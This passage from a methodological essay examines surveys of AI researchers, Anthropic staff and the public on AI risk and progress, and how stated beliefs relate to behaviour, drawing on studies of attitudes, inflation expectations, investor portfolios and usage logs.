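The claim that a typical machine-learning author gives a chance of about 5% would hold even if a fairly large number of sceptics were missing from the sample. This is partly because so many people choose that same round number, which also makes it a blunt measure. Missing sceptics would more easily change the share of respondents who answer 10% or more, and a critic could suspect that the true share is 30% rather than 40% without assuming anything implausible.

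Grace also defends the survey's 15% response rate as normal. In an analysis of 199 surveys, the median rate was 26%, and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people tended to get about 10%. This is a fair response to the criticism that the survey was badly run, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased.

### Asking for the main worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that asking for predictions treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They wanted to know what concerns researchers would raise unprompted.

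They drew their sample from a much wider group than AI Impacts did. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of the online repository arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, including scientists who only apply AI and social scientists who study it. They emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them between 20 June and 22 July 2024, offering no payment. The questionnaire was in English only. Of those who answered, 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

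O'Donovan and colleagues give their survey's response rate as 7.6%, counting all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, counting only the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. Counting the 5,318 who finished gives about 5%. All three rates are well below the 15% for AI Impacts' own survey. O'Donovan and colleagues say some self-selection is likely, but they didn't compare respondents with non-respondents.

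Of the respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought that the risks were greater. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

The team then asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and received 3,718 answers in the respondents' own words. One researcher read a tenth of them and drafted categories. The team refined these and applied them to the rest, giving up to three labels to an answer that mentioned several things.

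| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% figure for existential risk a "corrective" to the attention that the subject receives. Karanam, the team member who did most of the labelling, goes further in the subtitle of her own account, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, where she answers that the survey suggests not. In the text she is more careful and says that the 3% doesn't tell the full story, because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Some answers carry more than one label, so adding the categories for alignment and control and for disempowerment brings the total to at most 8.4%, still a small minority.

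The 97% of UCL respondents who did not name existential risk as their greatest worry may still be concerned about it. A researcher might see a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 90% chance that fabricated videos will disrupt the next election. Asked what worries her most, she might well say misinformation, because it is likely, close and already under way. In AI Impacts' survey, she would just as truthfully be in the majority who gave extinction at least a 5% chance.

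The open question measures *salience*, or what comes to mind first, while the closed question measures how probable respondents think something is when asked about it. A catastrophe they consider unlikely can easily get few mentions on the open question and still be given a probability high enough to be alarming on the closed one.

AI Impacts' own respondents also combined concern with optimism. The organisers described the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also reports that respondents were fairly optimistic overall, on average giving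 a 52% chance that the long-run impact of HLMI would be good or extremely good and a 27% chance that it would be bad or extremely bad. These answers are consistent with UCL's 87%.

Both question formats can produce misleading answers. People asked for a probability may invent one on the spot, and examples in the questionnaire can change it enormously. People asked for a single worry cannot name a second, and their answer may depend on last week's news. Asking the same people both questions, in random order, could show how widely concern about extinction is shared. If the 3% who name extinction also give most of the high probabilities for it, the concern is limited to a small group. If high probabilities are common among people who name misinformation, many researchers hold a belief about extinction that they seldom think about.

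Background beliefs also seem to affect which concerns come to mind. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the questionnaire did not define, is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Karanam reports no such difference between industry and universities, where about 3% of each group named existential risk.

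### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Surveys that recruit from lists of academic authors reach few people at the handful of companies that build the most capable models. In October 2026 Anthropic, one of those companies, published *The AI Expectations Gap*, which compares its own staff with the American public. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults from 11 to 23 August 2026 and weighted the results to match the population. Anthropic surveyed its staff from 9 to 12 August and received 1,334 responses. The main figures are also reported by the Indian broadcaster NDTV and by the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid in *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

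| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, conduct and publish a scientific study like a qualified professional | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will carry out a study on its own by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own work AI could do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| AI could do at least 80% of own work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | More than 50% |
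| AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

The US public and Anthropic's staff largely agree about what AI can do now but disagree about what it will do next. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of US adults thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of Anthropic's staff. The staff's median estimates were that AI already does 51% of the work of building a leading AI model, and will do 80% by the end of 2027 and 95% by 2030.

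The public and the staff may agree about the present partly by coincidence. A quarter of the public might credit AI with independent research because of headlines, and a quarter of the staff because of something they saw at work. The two groups may also have different systems in mind, or different ideas of what counts as a publishable study.

Anthropic also asked about US unemployment in 2030. Most staff expected it to exceed 12%, while most American workers expected around 8% or lower, according to Business Insider figures relayed by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 内部调查*. The rate was 4.2% at the time. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to agree about how automation would affect jobs but disagree about how much of it is coming.

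The report's growth figures reflect respondents' expectations less directly. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* explains that its economists ask about five things: what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how much it will do unaided, how far it will raise productivity and how long displaced workers will need to find new jobs. They then feed the answers into a model of the economy. The median American's answers imply growth of 5.4% in 2030 and the median employee's 17.1%, compared with actual growth of 2.2% the year before the survey. Respondents didn't have to forecast growth themselves, and some whose answers imply 17% might have thought that figure too high.

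Another 23,075 people filled in the questionnaire on the website of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, and their answers imply growth of 12.5%. Anthropic acknowledges that these visitors selected themselves. The group is twice the size of the Morning Consult sample but less representative of Americans, because people who seek out an AI company's economic forecasts are unusual. Small opt-in polls have the same problem and are also imprecise, since even a random sample of 100 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. An opt-in sample can show that somebody holds a view, and perhaps suggest questions for a better survey, but it can't show how common the view is.

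Public expectations may also be less settled than a single survey suggests. Morning Consult surveyed 7,613 adults in September and found that 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39%. The increase is too large to be explained by chance alone in samples of this size, but it could reflect a difference in who agreed to answer.

### How much of the gap comes from jobs and habits

Anthropic's employees mostly work at computers, unlike many Americans. IT之家 reports that mechanics and workers in production and transport expected AI to take over the smallest share of their work. So a bus driver and a programmer could agree completely about the future of AI and still give very different answers about their own jobs.

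Some comparisons in the report help to remove this effect. Americans who work in computing, engineering and science said that AI could do 33% of their work by 2030, against 28% for all workers. Among those technical workers who use AI regularly, the figure was 40%. Technical work and regular AI use therefore account for 12 points, or about a quarter, of the 47-point gap between all workers and Anthropic's staff. The other 35 points separate Anthropic's staff from people with quite similar jobs and AI habits.

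General expectations follow the same pattern. Anthropic asked about eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Among Americans who had never used AI, 28% thought it would manage at least seven of them by 2030, compared with 56% of those who used it regularly at work and 96% of Anthropic's staff.

An earlier Anthropic study linked survey answers from about 9,700 users of Claude, its AI model, to records of how they used it. People who delegated more to Claude expected it to take over more of their work within a year, according to *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work* in The New Indian Express. Seeing Claude succeed may have raised their expectations, or they may have delegated more because they already expected a lot from it.

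The comparison lacks a third group, AI researchers who work outside Anthropic. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found in 2024 that experts in general differ from the public in their predictions about AI, so some of the gap probably comes from expertise rather than from working at Anthropic.

### Surveying staff without their employer

When Anthropic surveys its own staff, it can be sure that the respondents work there, but they are answering their employer. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) lists *social desirability* as a common survey bias, in which people answer sensitive questions in the way they think others will approve of. An employee who privately expects progress to stall may hesitate to say so on a company form, even an anonymous one.

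The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for employee protections, has designed a survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers what concerns staff might raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies handle such concerns. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about where they work. The organisers advise them to use a personal device on a private network, and promise not to record IP addresses.

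If respondents don't have to give a name or an employer, anyone could pretend to work at OpenAI. AIWI describes four safeguards against this. It recruits through channels that give some assurance of who is entering, checks for odd patterns in how people move through the questionnaire, includes trivia that only an insider would be likely to know, and afterwards removes responses with contradictory answers.

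None of these proves employment. A former employee might pass the trivia questions, and a real employee in the legal department might fail them. Stronger proof, such as a message from a company email address, would create a record that an employer could find. AIWI promises to collect no metadata but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Perhaps the promise covers only data that can identify someone. AIWI plans to publish a report, and it will have to persuade readers that the respondents are genuine without revealing who they are.

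### Why company staff expect faster progress

Interviews give people room to explain a view but can't measure how many people hold it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025 about whether AI would soon automate AI research itself. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits.

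Twenty of the 25 people interviewed called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This share can't be generalized to the field, because the team sought out people who had published on the subject and asked early participants to recommend others. The interviews are more useful for comparing groups. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. There were exceptions, including a professor who saw nothing to prevent AI from doing a doctoral student's work. The team used Claude to sort the interviews into these positions, and a single author developed the themes, so the boundaries between groups are approximate.

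The participants' simplest explanation for the divide was that insiders have better information. A researcher who had left one of the companies said that insiders remember what the models could do two and four years earlier, and which arguments for an imminent slowdown proved false. IT之家 adds that Anthropic's staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before release.

TecnoAndroid objects that if privileged access explained the gap, staff and the public should also disagree about what AI can do today. This objection works against the idea that staff expect more because they have seen a better model, but not against the former employee's argument, which is about how fast models improve. Someone who has watched several generations of models arrive may rate the current one no higher than an outsider does, but have a much clearer sense of how quickly the previous one became obsolete.

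Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, says the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. If so, its staff have useful evidence about what other offices will soon be like. But most companies have to fit the same tools into less flexible organisations, and a head start in using today's models is little help in predicting what the models of 2030 will do.

Self-selection would produce the same gap even if company staff had no better information. Participants at the companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities to work there. If the people who apply to Anthropic are mostly those who expect rapid progress, its staff will already be optimistic when they start.

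Outsiders' first explanation is usually financial interest. Anthropic sells Claude, and the value of AI companies depends heavily on what people expect AI to do. More sceptical interviewees said that companies answerable to investors have a reason to exaggerate. Deliberate exaggeration seems unlikely to explain the staff's answers, since a forecast of unemployment above 12% is poor publicity. More plausibly, people find it easier to believe forecasts that make their work important and their shares valuable.

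Other surveys suggest that working for a company is not enough to produce high expectations. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. Asked on a five-point scale whether existing methods of machine learning can produce AGI, respondents in industry averaged 2.29, academics 2.40 and AI safety researchers 3.57. Fewer than twenty respondents worked in industry, too few to make the small difference between them and academics meaningful, but there is no sign of industry optimism. In the UCL survey, company researchers were more likely than others to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). Most industry researchers don't work at a company like Anthropic, so an industry average may hide higher expectations that exist only at the few companies building the largest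 models.

Field's survey also helps check how much a small, committed group can distort a result. About 9% of his respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme he also belonged to. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Even if every safety researcher agreed, the figure for everyone else would be about 75%.

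Shared culture affects both company and academic researchers. Company researchers described regular discussions of self-improving AI, which their leaders encouraged. Academics said that their profession rewards criticism, and that colleagues have heard many broken promises about AI and might treat someone who brings up self-improving AI as "a bit of a crackpot". Colleagues may therefore influence academics' doubts as much as they influence company researchers' confidence, and academics' answers are not a neutral baseline for measuring the companies' bias.

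All four explanations predict that staff at AI companies will expect faster progress than the public does, so more surveys comparing the two groups can't distinguish between the explanations. A company could help distinguish between them by asking recruits for their forecasts before they start and again a year later. High forecasts at the start would suggest self-selection, and forecasts that rose during the year would suggest information or culture.

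A survey could separate the effect of information from other influences by including outside testers who examine unreleased models for governments or non-profits. These testers see much of what the staff see but don't own shares in the company. If their forecasts match the staff's, access probably matters more than money. Comparing employees who do the same job but own very different amounts of stock would test financial interest more directly, though long-serving staff tend to have more shares and more experience.

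Comparing employees within a company would help too. A recruiter and a research scientist at Anthropic share an employer and perhaps a financial interest in its success, but the scientist knows far more about the next model. If they give the same forecasts, inside information can't be the main cause, unless the scientist has shared it with the recruiter.

Former staff are an imperfect comparison, even though they have left the company's culture and the four in the Field interviews had mixed views. People who leave may have doubted the company's forecasts to begin with, and some still own its shares.

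About nine in ten of Anthropic's staff expect AI to carry out a scientific study on its own by 2027, compared with 38% of US adults. If the staff turn out to be right, that will strengthen the case that they have better information, although a group that always expects fast progress will also be right whenever progress is fast.

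## How attitudes, reported behaviour and observed behaviour are measured separately

Anthropic's staff could sincerely expect AI to do most of their work by 2030 and still plan their careers as if it won't. The easiest way to find out is to add a survey question asking whether they have changed their plans because of AI. If those who expect the fastest progress are also the most likely to say yes, their expectations seem to predict their behaviour.

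People's answers about their expectations and their behaviour can agree even if the expectations have no effect on the behaviour, because the same person gives both answers within fifteen minutes. An engineer who has just watched Claude fix a difficult bug may give an early date for HLMI and also overestimate how much she uses Claude. If she has written that AI will transform her profession, she may not want to admit later in the survey that she has done nothing about it. And if she can't remember what she did last spring, she may infer it from what she believes now.

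Survey answers about expectations and behaviour can correlate even when researchers' actual expectations and behaviour don't. A *correlation* measures how closely two things rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. If expectations and behaviour are unrelated, but mood on the day pushes both answers in the same direction and accounts for 30% of the variation in each, the answers will have a correlation of 0.3. Surveying more people won't remove this correlation, because mood affects their answers too.

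### Four designs

| Design | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about both at once | An expectation or attitude with reported behaviour | Memory, mood and the wish to look consistent affect both answers |
| Recontact people later | An earlier answer with later behaviour | People drop out, and the first survey may change what they do |
| Link answers to records | An answer with observed behaviour | Records cover only what someone logged |
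| Offer a paid choice | An answer with a choice that pays more if the belief is right | The choice is small and artificial |

Interviewing people again later gives their mood time to change. It also establishes that the belief came before the behaviour, although an older habit may have produced both. But the first interview can influence what people do. When Williams, Block and Fitzsimons (2006) asked students about their intentions to exercise, the share who reported exercising two months later rose from 14% to 26%. Similarly, a researcher asked whether she plans to work on AI safety may think about it seriously for the first time.

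Records don't depend on the respondent's memory, but someone has to match them to the survey answers, so respondents give up some anonymity. Records can also be late or incomplete. A researcher's move into safety work might appear in her publication list perhaps two years later, and the list would not include her unpublished work at a company.

Few other considerations affect a person's choice between two small bets for money. Her family, visa and mortgage hardly matter there, although they all affect whether she changes jobs.

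None of these designs proves that the belief caused the behaviour. To show that, an experimenter has to change the beliefs of a randomly chosen group, for example by giving half the participants new information, and then compare what the two groups do. One experiment on employers has done this.

### Why attitudes predict single acts poorly

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time of widespread prejudice against Asians. Only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to the same places and asked whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

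Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that, on LaPiere's view, the questionnaire had failed to measure the hotels' attitudes, although many people have read his study as proof that attitudes don't guide behaviour. For him, an attitude was a tendency to act in a certain way, so the hotels' true attitude was the one they showed at the front desk. The written replies may also have differed from the hotels' behaviour because the person who answered the letter wasn't the clerk on duty, or because an unnamed "member of the Chinese race" is easier to refuse than a pleasant couple standing in the lobby with an American friend.

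In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker concluded from a review of studies that attitudes were more likely to be "unrelated or only slightly related to overt behaviors" than closely related to them (quoted in Frymier and Nadler, *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*, 2017). Later evidence suggests that he was too pessimistic. Kraus, in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and future behaviour. If both follow a bell curve, about 62% of people whose attitude is more favourable than average will also be above average in the corresponding behaviour, compared with 50% if there were no link.

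Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that many early studies failed to predict behaviour from attitudes because their attitude questions didn't match the behaviour. An act has four elements: the action, its target, its context and its time. They held that an attitude predicts an act well only if the question about the attitude covers the same four elements. "How concerned are you about AI?" specifies only a target. To predict whether researchers will sign a particular open letter, a survey would have to ask how they feel about signing (action) that letter (target) publicly under their own names (context) this month (time).

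According to *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, a handbook chapter, general attitudes correlate well with broad patterns of behaviour, even though they don't predict specific acts. Each act has its own obstacles, and these tend to cancel out over many acts. Suppose concern about AI correlates at 0.2 with each of ten acts, such as signing a letter, changing research topic or turning down a job, and the acts also correlate at 0.2 with one another. Concern will then correlate at about 0.38 with the number of acts a person performs. Someone who checks only for signatures could easily miss this pattern and conclude that worried researchers don't act on their concern.

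A question that closely matches an act, such as "Will you sign this letter tomorrow?", should predict that act very well, but a funder or regulator would learn almost nothing from the answers about whether beliefs about AI affect conduct. A broad question about those beliefs is more interesting but predicts each act less well. Two studies that differ in how broad their questions are can therefore report very different correlations without contradicting each other.

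Kraus found that attitudes predict behaviour much better when people are certain of them, hold them steadily, recall them easily or base them on direct experience. The average difference was about as large as that between correlations of 0.20 and 0.53. An engineer's opinion of the coding tool she uses every day has most of these qualities, so it should predict behaviour better than a date for HLMI that someone works out for the first time on a web form, which has none of them.

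### From intention to action

Intentions are closer to action than attitudes are, and they predict it better. Paschal Sheeran's *Intention—Behavior Relations* (2002) combined ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies and compared intentions with behaviour measured later, according to Sheeran and Webb (2016). McDermott (2016) gives the average correlation as 0.53, which means that intentions account for 28% of the variation in behaviour.

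This correlation may exaggerate the effect of intentions, because people often intend to do what they already do. A researcher who has worked on safety for five years will say she intends to continue, and she probably will, but habit and her employment contract may influence her more than her intention does.

In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran tried to isolate the effect of intentions on behaviour. They collected 47 experiments that strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group and then compared its behaviour with a control group's. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people differ) and changed behaviour by 0.36. The average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but did more of the intended behaviour than about 64%.

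In the experiments, behaviour moved by 0.55 standard deviations for each standard deviation of change in intention. A correlation of 0.53 would predict almost exactly that if it arose entirely because intentions cause behaviour, though psychologists often present the result as evidence of a large gap between the two. The comparison is rough, and some treatments probably also changed behaviour in other ways, for example by teaching people a skill. Still, the experiments suggest that strengthening people's intentions changes what they do, by roughly half as much in standard deviations.

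### Betting on inflation

Expectations are different from both attitudes and intentions, and the best evidence on whether people act on them comes from economics. In *Inflation Expectations and Behavior*, Armantier, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2015) asked American adults in the summer of 2010 how much prices would rise over the next twelve months. More than thirty questions later, respondents made ten choices between two investments. One paid a fixed sum that rose in steps from $100 to $550 across the ten choices (or fell, for some respondents). The other paid $5,000 × (11% − inflation), so it would pay $450 if inflation was 2% and $300 if it was 5%.

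Someone who expects 5% inflation and cares only about the average payoff should choose the inflation-linked investment when the fixed sum is below $300, and the fixed sum when it is above $300. Researchers can therefore infer the inflation rate a respondent expects from the point at which she switches. Two randomly chosen respondents received money a year later, based on one of their choices.

Respondents' choices matched their stated expectations well. Those who always took the fixed sum had predicted average inflation of 9.3%, and the average prediction generally fell as people stayed longer with the inflation-linked investment. Five months later the team asked the same people again, and 95% took part. Of those who made coherent choices in both waves, about 80% changed their choices in line with the change in their expectations, or changed neither much. The correlation between the two changes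 was −0.49, and it should be negative because a person who comes to expect more inflation should switch to the fixed sum sooner.

Armantier and colleagues also tested the size of the changes. They estimated each person's willingness to take risks from the first set of choices, then combined it with the person's new expectations to predict the second set. The prediction was exactly right for 41% of people, compared with 16% if they had chosen at random, and it was within one question for 64%. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy because they cover only the 502 people who gave usable, coherent answers in both waves. Another 269 people started the study but were left out, and those who scored poorly on numeracy and financial literacy were more likely to be excluded.

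Respondents might still have remembered their forecast and chosen whatever matched it, to look consistent. But only 32% in the first wave and 41% in the second switched exactly where a risk-neutral person with the same forecast would have, and many of the others deviated in the direction that their stated willingness to take risks implied. The team concedes that respondents could also have adjusted their answers about risk to fit their other answers.

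People acted on their expectations even when these were wrong. In the second wave, people predicted inflation of 4.8% on average, but it was 2.9% over the following year. The team says economists who want to predict households' decisions need to know what people truly believe, whether or not it is accurate.

The experiment gave people an explicit opportunity to use their beliefs about inflation. As Armantier and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that people think about inflation when they buy a car. A similar experiment could let AI researchers choose between a fixed sum and a payment that depends on whether AI passes some test within a year. This design would work poorly for HLMI itself, because few people would be motivated by $300 they might not receive until 2047, and respondents who expect HLMI to cause a catastrophe when it arrives would have little reason to value a payment made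 then.

Company shares would be a further complication. Armantier and colleagues note that paying people for their forecasts reveals their true beliefs only if they have no other stake in the event. An employee whose shares will rise sharply if AI advances quickly might sensibly bet on slow progress as insurance, even while expecting rapid progress.

### Investors with half a million dollars

The asset manager Vanguard surveyed its American clients every two months and linked their answers to their accounts. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues analysed the results in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2021). Between February 2017 and June 2020, Vanguard collected 46,419 responses from clients who held an average of about $520,000 with the company. Only 2.5% to 4% of clients responded when Vanguard first contacted them, and those who did were older, richer and more active than the rest.

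Clients who expected higher returns did hold more shares. For each additional percentage point of expected return on the stock market over the next year, the proportion of a client's portfolio in shares was 0.7 points higher. A standard model by the economist Robert Merton predicts a much stronger response:

$$\text{share in stocks}=\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{E[R]-R_f}{\mathrm{Var}[R]}$$

Here *E*[*R*] is the return the investor expects from stocks, *R*<sub>f</sub> is the return on a safe asset, Var[*R*] is the variance of stock returns (the square of their standard deviation) and *γ* is the investor's aversion to risk. Stock returns have a standard deviation of about 20% a year, so their variance is about 0.04. With a realistic *γ* of 4, one extra percentage point of expected return should raise the share of the portfolio held in stocks by 1/(4 × 0.04), or 6.25 percentage points. To produce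 the observed increase of 0.7 points, *γ* would have to be about 36, far above the range of 3 to 10 found in most experiments.

One in ten responses predicted a return of −1% or lower, and one in ten predicted 10% or higher. Based on the observed relationship, a client who predicts 10% holds about 8 percentage points more in shares than one who predicts −1%. Under the model, the difference should be 69 points.

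### How noise hides a real link

Part of the shortfall comes from the answers themselves. People misread questions, round their numbers and guess, so each answer is the respondent's true belief plus some error. The *reliability* of a measure is the fraction of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them. Random errors add variation to both measures without adding any connection between them, so the connection becomes a smaller part of the total:

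$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_x\times\text{reliability}_y}$$

If the true correlation between an expectation and a behaviour is 0.5, and the measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √0.42, or about 0.32. This would suggest that the expectation accounts for about 10% of the variation in behaviour, when it actually accounts for 25%.

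A researcher who knows the reliabilities can use the formula in reverse to recover the true correlation of 0.5. She can estimate the reliabilities by asking people the same question twice, or in two forms. But the formula holds only if the errors are independent. Something that affects both answers, such as a passing mood, can create a correlation. An observed correlation of 0.3 from a single questionnaire might therefore come from a true correlation of 0.5 measured noisily, or from a mood that affected both answers when there was no true relationship. Noise is an even greater problem for a gap score, which subtracts a measure of what people do from a measure of what they value or expect, and so contains the errors of both.

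The Vanguard survey asked for the expected return in two forms, as a single number and as a set of probabilities for different ranges. The two answers had a correlation of only 0.49, though the same people gave them a few minutes apart. Giglio and colleagues used each form to correct for errors in the other, and the effect of one extra point of expected return rose from 0.69 to 1.18 points. That would mean roughly 60% of the variation in the stated expectations was real. Some errors probably affected both forms, in which case the corrected figure is still too low.

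Even after this correction, investors responded only about a fifth as strongly as the model predicts with a *γ* of 4. Most of the remaining gap seems to come from inertia and obstacles. The response was 0.74 points for people who rarely traded and 1.76 for those who traded most. It was 0.81 for people with little confidence in their forecast and 1.45 for the most confident. The same clients also followed their beliefs more closely in accounts where selling shares didn't trigger a tax bill.

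Giglio and colleagues then picked out investors who traded and logged in often, were extremely confident and had tax-advantaged accounts. These investors' response was 3.6 points, not far from the model's prediction. So few investors met all these criteria that the estimate is very imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from about 1 to 6 points.

Changes in belief barely predicted when people would trade, but when they did trade, their beliefs helped to predict whether they bought or sold shares, and how much. Researchers' careers may work in the same way. A scientist who comes to expect HLMI ten years sooner probably won't resign that month, but she may move when her contract ends or her children change schools, and her expectations may then influence where she goes. A survey that looks for job changes soon after a change in forecasts would miss this. It would be better to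 follow researchers who are changing jobs anyway and see whether those who expect HLMI sooner choose different employers.

### What Anthropic asks its staff to remember

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is an example of measuring reported behaviour. It asks the company's researchers and engineers 24 questions, including what share of their work involved Claude or other AI tools twelve months ago, what share involves Claude now and what share will involve it twelve months from now. It also asks which tasks they use Claude for, how it affects their productivity and how much of their work they could hand over to it completely.

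Such a survey can record information that logs don't contain, because only the staff can say which of their work with Claude would otherwise not have happened, or which they would have disliked doing themselves. Their answers about current use are probably also a fair guide to which tasks they use Claude for most.

The figures for the previous year are much less reliable. Few people know what share of their work involved AI in a particular month, so they are likely to start from what they do now and subtract what they think has changed. An engineer who believes that AI is advancing quickly will subtract more when estimating the past and add more when predicting the future, so her answers will show rapid growth in both periods. Because respondents use the same belief for both estimates, past and predicted growth will be highly correlated.

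The answer options add to the error in these self-reports. Respondents choose from five bands, each 20 percentage points wide. If an engineer's use rose from 45% to 65%, she should move up one band. If she misremembers last year's figure as 35%, she moves up two, which doubles her apparent growth. On productivity, the form offers six options for getting more done and only one for getting less done. Staff may also misjudge how AI affects their productivity, since developers in a trial by the evaluation group METR were wrong about whether it had made them faster or slower.

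Respondents give their names in the first question. Anthropic could in principle use the names to check the answers against its own logs, and so compare reported behaviour with observed behaviour. But employees who know their employer will see their names have a reason to report enthusiastic use of its product. Anthropic could avoid the memory problem more easily by asking the same people about their current use each year and leaving out the question about the past.

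### Answers linked to usage logs

The survey of about 9,700 Claude users comes closer to measuring observed behaviour. It found that people who delegate more expect AI to take over more of their work. According to the *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic opened the survey in April 2026 and linked the answers to usage between mid-May and early June. It sampled up to 20 Claude sessions per person and excluded anyone with fewer than five.

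A classifier then labelled each session as automated or not. A session counted as automated if the user handed over a task with little further input, as in "translate this document", or only sent back corrections. A person's *automation share* is the fraction of their sessions that were automated. Respondents also chose one of five bands to estimate how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own today, and did the same for twelve months ahead. Nearly 60% chose a higher band for the following year, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work by then.

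People with a higher automation share gave higher answers for both dates. Poor memory or a wish to look consistent can't explain this, because automation share came from the logs and not from the respondents. But their forecasts may just carry forward their opinion of today's AI, which also rises with automation share. People who differed in occupation, country and experience disagreed about what AI can do now, yet expected it to improve by about the same amount. Automation share may therefore be more closely related to what people think of the current Claude than to how fast they expect AI to progress.

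The logs are also noisy. If half of a person's sessions are automated in the long run, a random sample of 20 will typically miss the true share by about 11 percentage points, and a sample of five by about 22. The automation share seems to have a standard deviation of about 22 points, based on Anthropic's figures for the difference between men and women. So even for people with all 20 sessions, up to a quarter of the variation could be sampling error. The true relationship between delegation and expectations is therefore probably stronger than the published charts show.

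The question and the behaviour also don't match in the way Ajzen and Fishbein recommend. The question is about the respondent's job and covers all AI, while the logs cover only Claude and the sampled sessions can include recipes and holiday plans. Anthropic found the same pattern when it used the share of sessions devoted to work, which suggests the mismatch isn't responsible for the result.

Anthropic leaves open whether delegating raises people's expectations or higher expectations lead people to delegate more. The usage data come from the weeks after the survey opened, which does little to settle the question because someone who delegated heavily in May had probably done so in March.

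People with a higher automation share were also more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, their job security and the meaning of their work. This could be because enthusiasts delegate more, so Anthropic checked whether the result depended on how long people had used Claude, assuming that early adopters are more enthusiastic. Length of use made little difference, but it is a crude measure of enthusiasm because enthusiastic new users would count as unenthusiastic.

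By contrast, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a survey without linked records, found that the users who reported the largest speedups were more worried about AI displacing people from jobs. The findings are compatible if reported speed and observed delegation measure different habits, or if people worry about jobs in general while feeling safe in their own. The linked survey gives some support to the second explanation, because respondents thought their colleagues, especially junior ones, were more likely than themselves to lose their jobs.

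Some survey answers are still self-reports, even when they are linked to logs. Heavy delegators said they were learning as much as everyone else, but Anthropic acknowledges that their skills could be eroding without their noticing. Finding out would require testing what they can still do without Claude.

By surveying the same people again, Anthropic could see whether those with high expectations in one year delegate more in the next than others who started from the same level of delegation. It could also check whether heavy delegators raise their expectations more. Neither comparison would include people who hardly use Claude, because the sample requires at least five sessions. That excludes the clearest example of a person who doesn't act on her beliefs, someone who thinks AI could do most of her job but almost never uses it.

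## How survey answers are combined into a sentiment index

A *sentiment index* combines answers to several questions about attitudes and expectations into one number that is tracked over time. The answer to any single question depends partly on its wording and on the respondent's mood that day, and combining answers cancels out some of this noise. Economists have tracked consumer sentiment this way for decades and have tested whether it predicts what people buy. Nobody has tested an index of AI researchers' sentiment as thoroughly, so consumer sentiment is the best guide to how one might work.

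### The Michigan formula

According to the University of Michigan's *Survey Description*, the economist George Katona founded the university's Surveys of Consumers in 1946. Its best-known product, the Index of Consumer Sentiment, uses five questions. Americans say whether:

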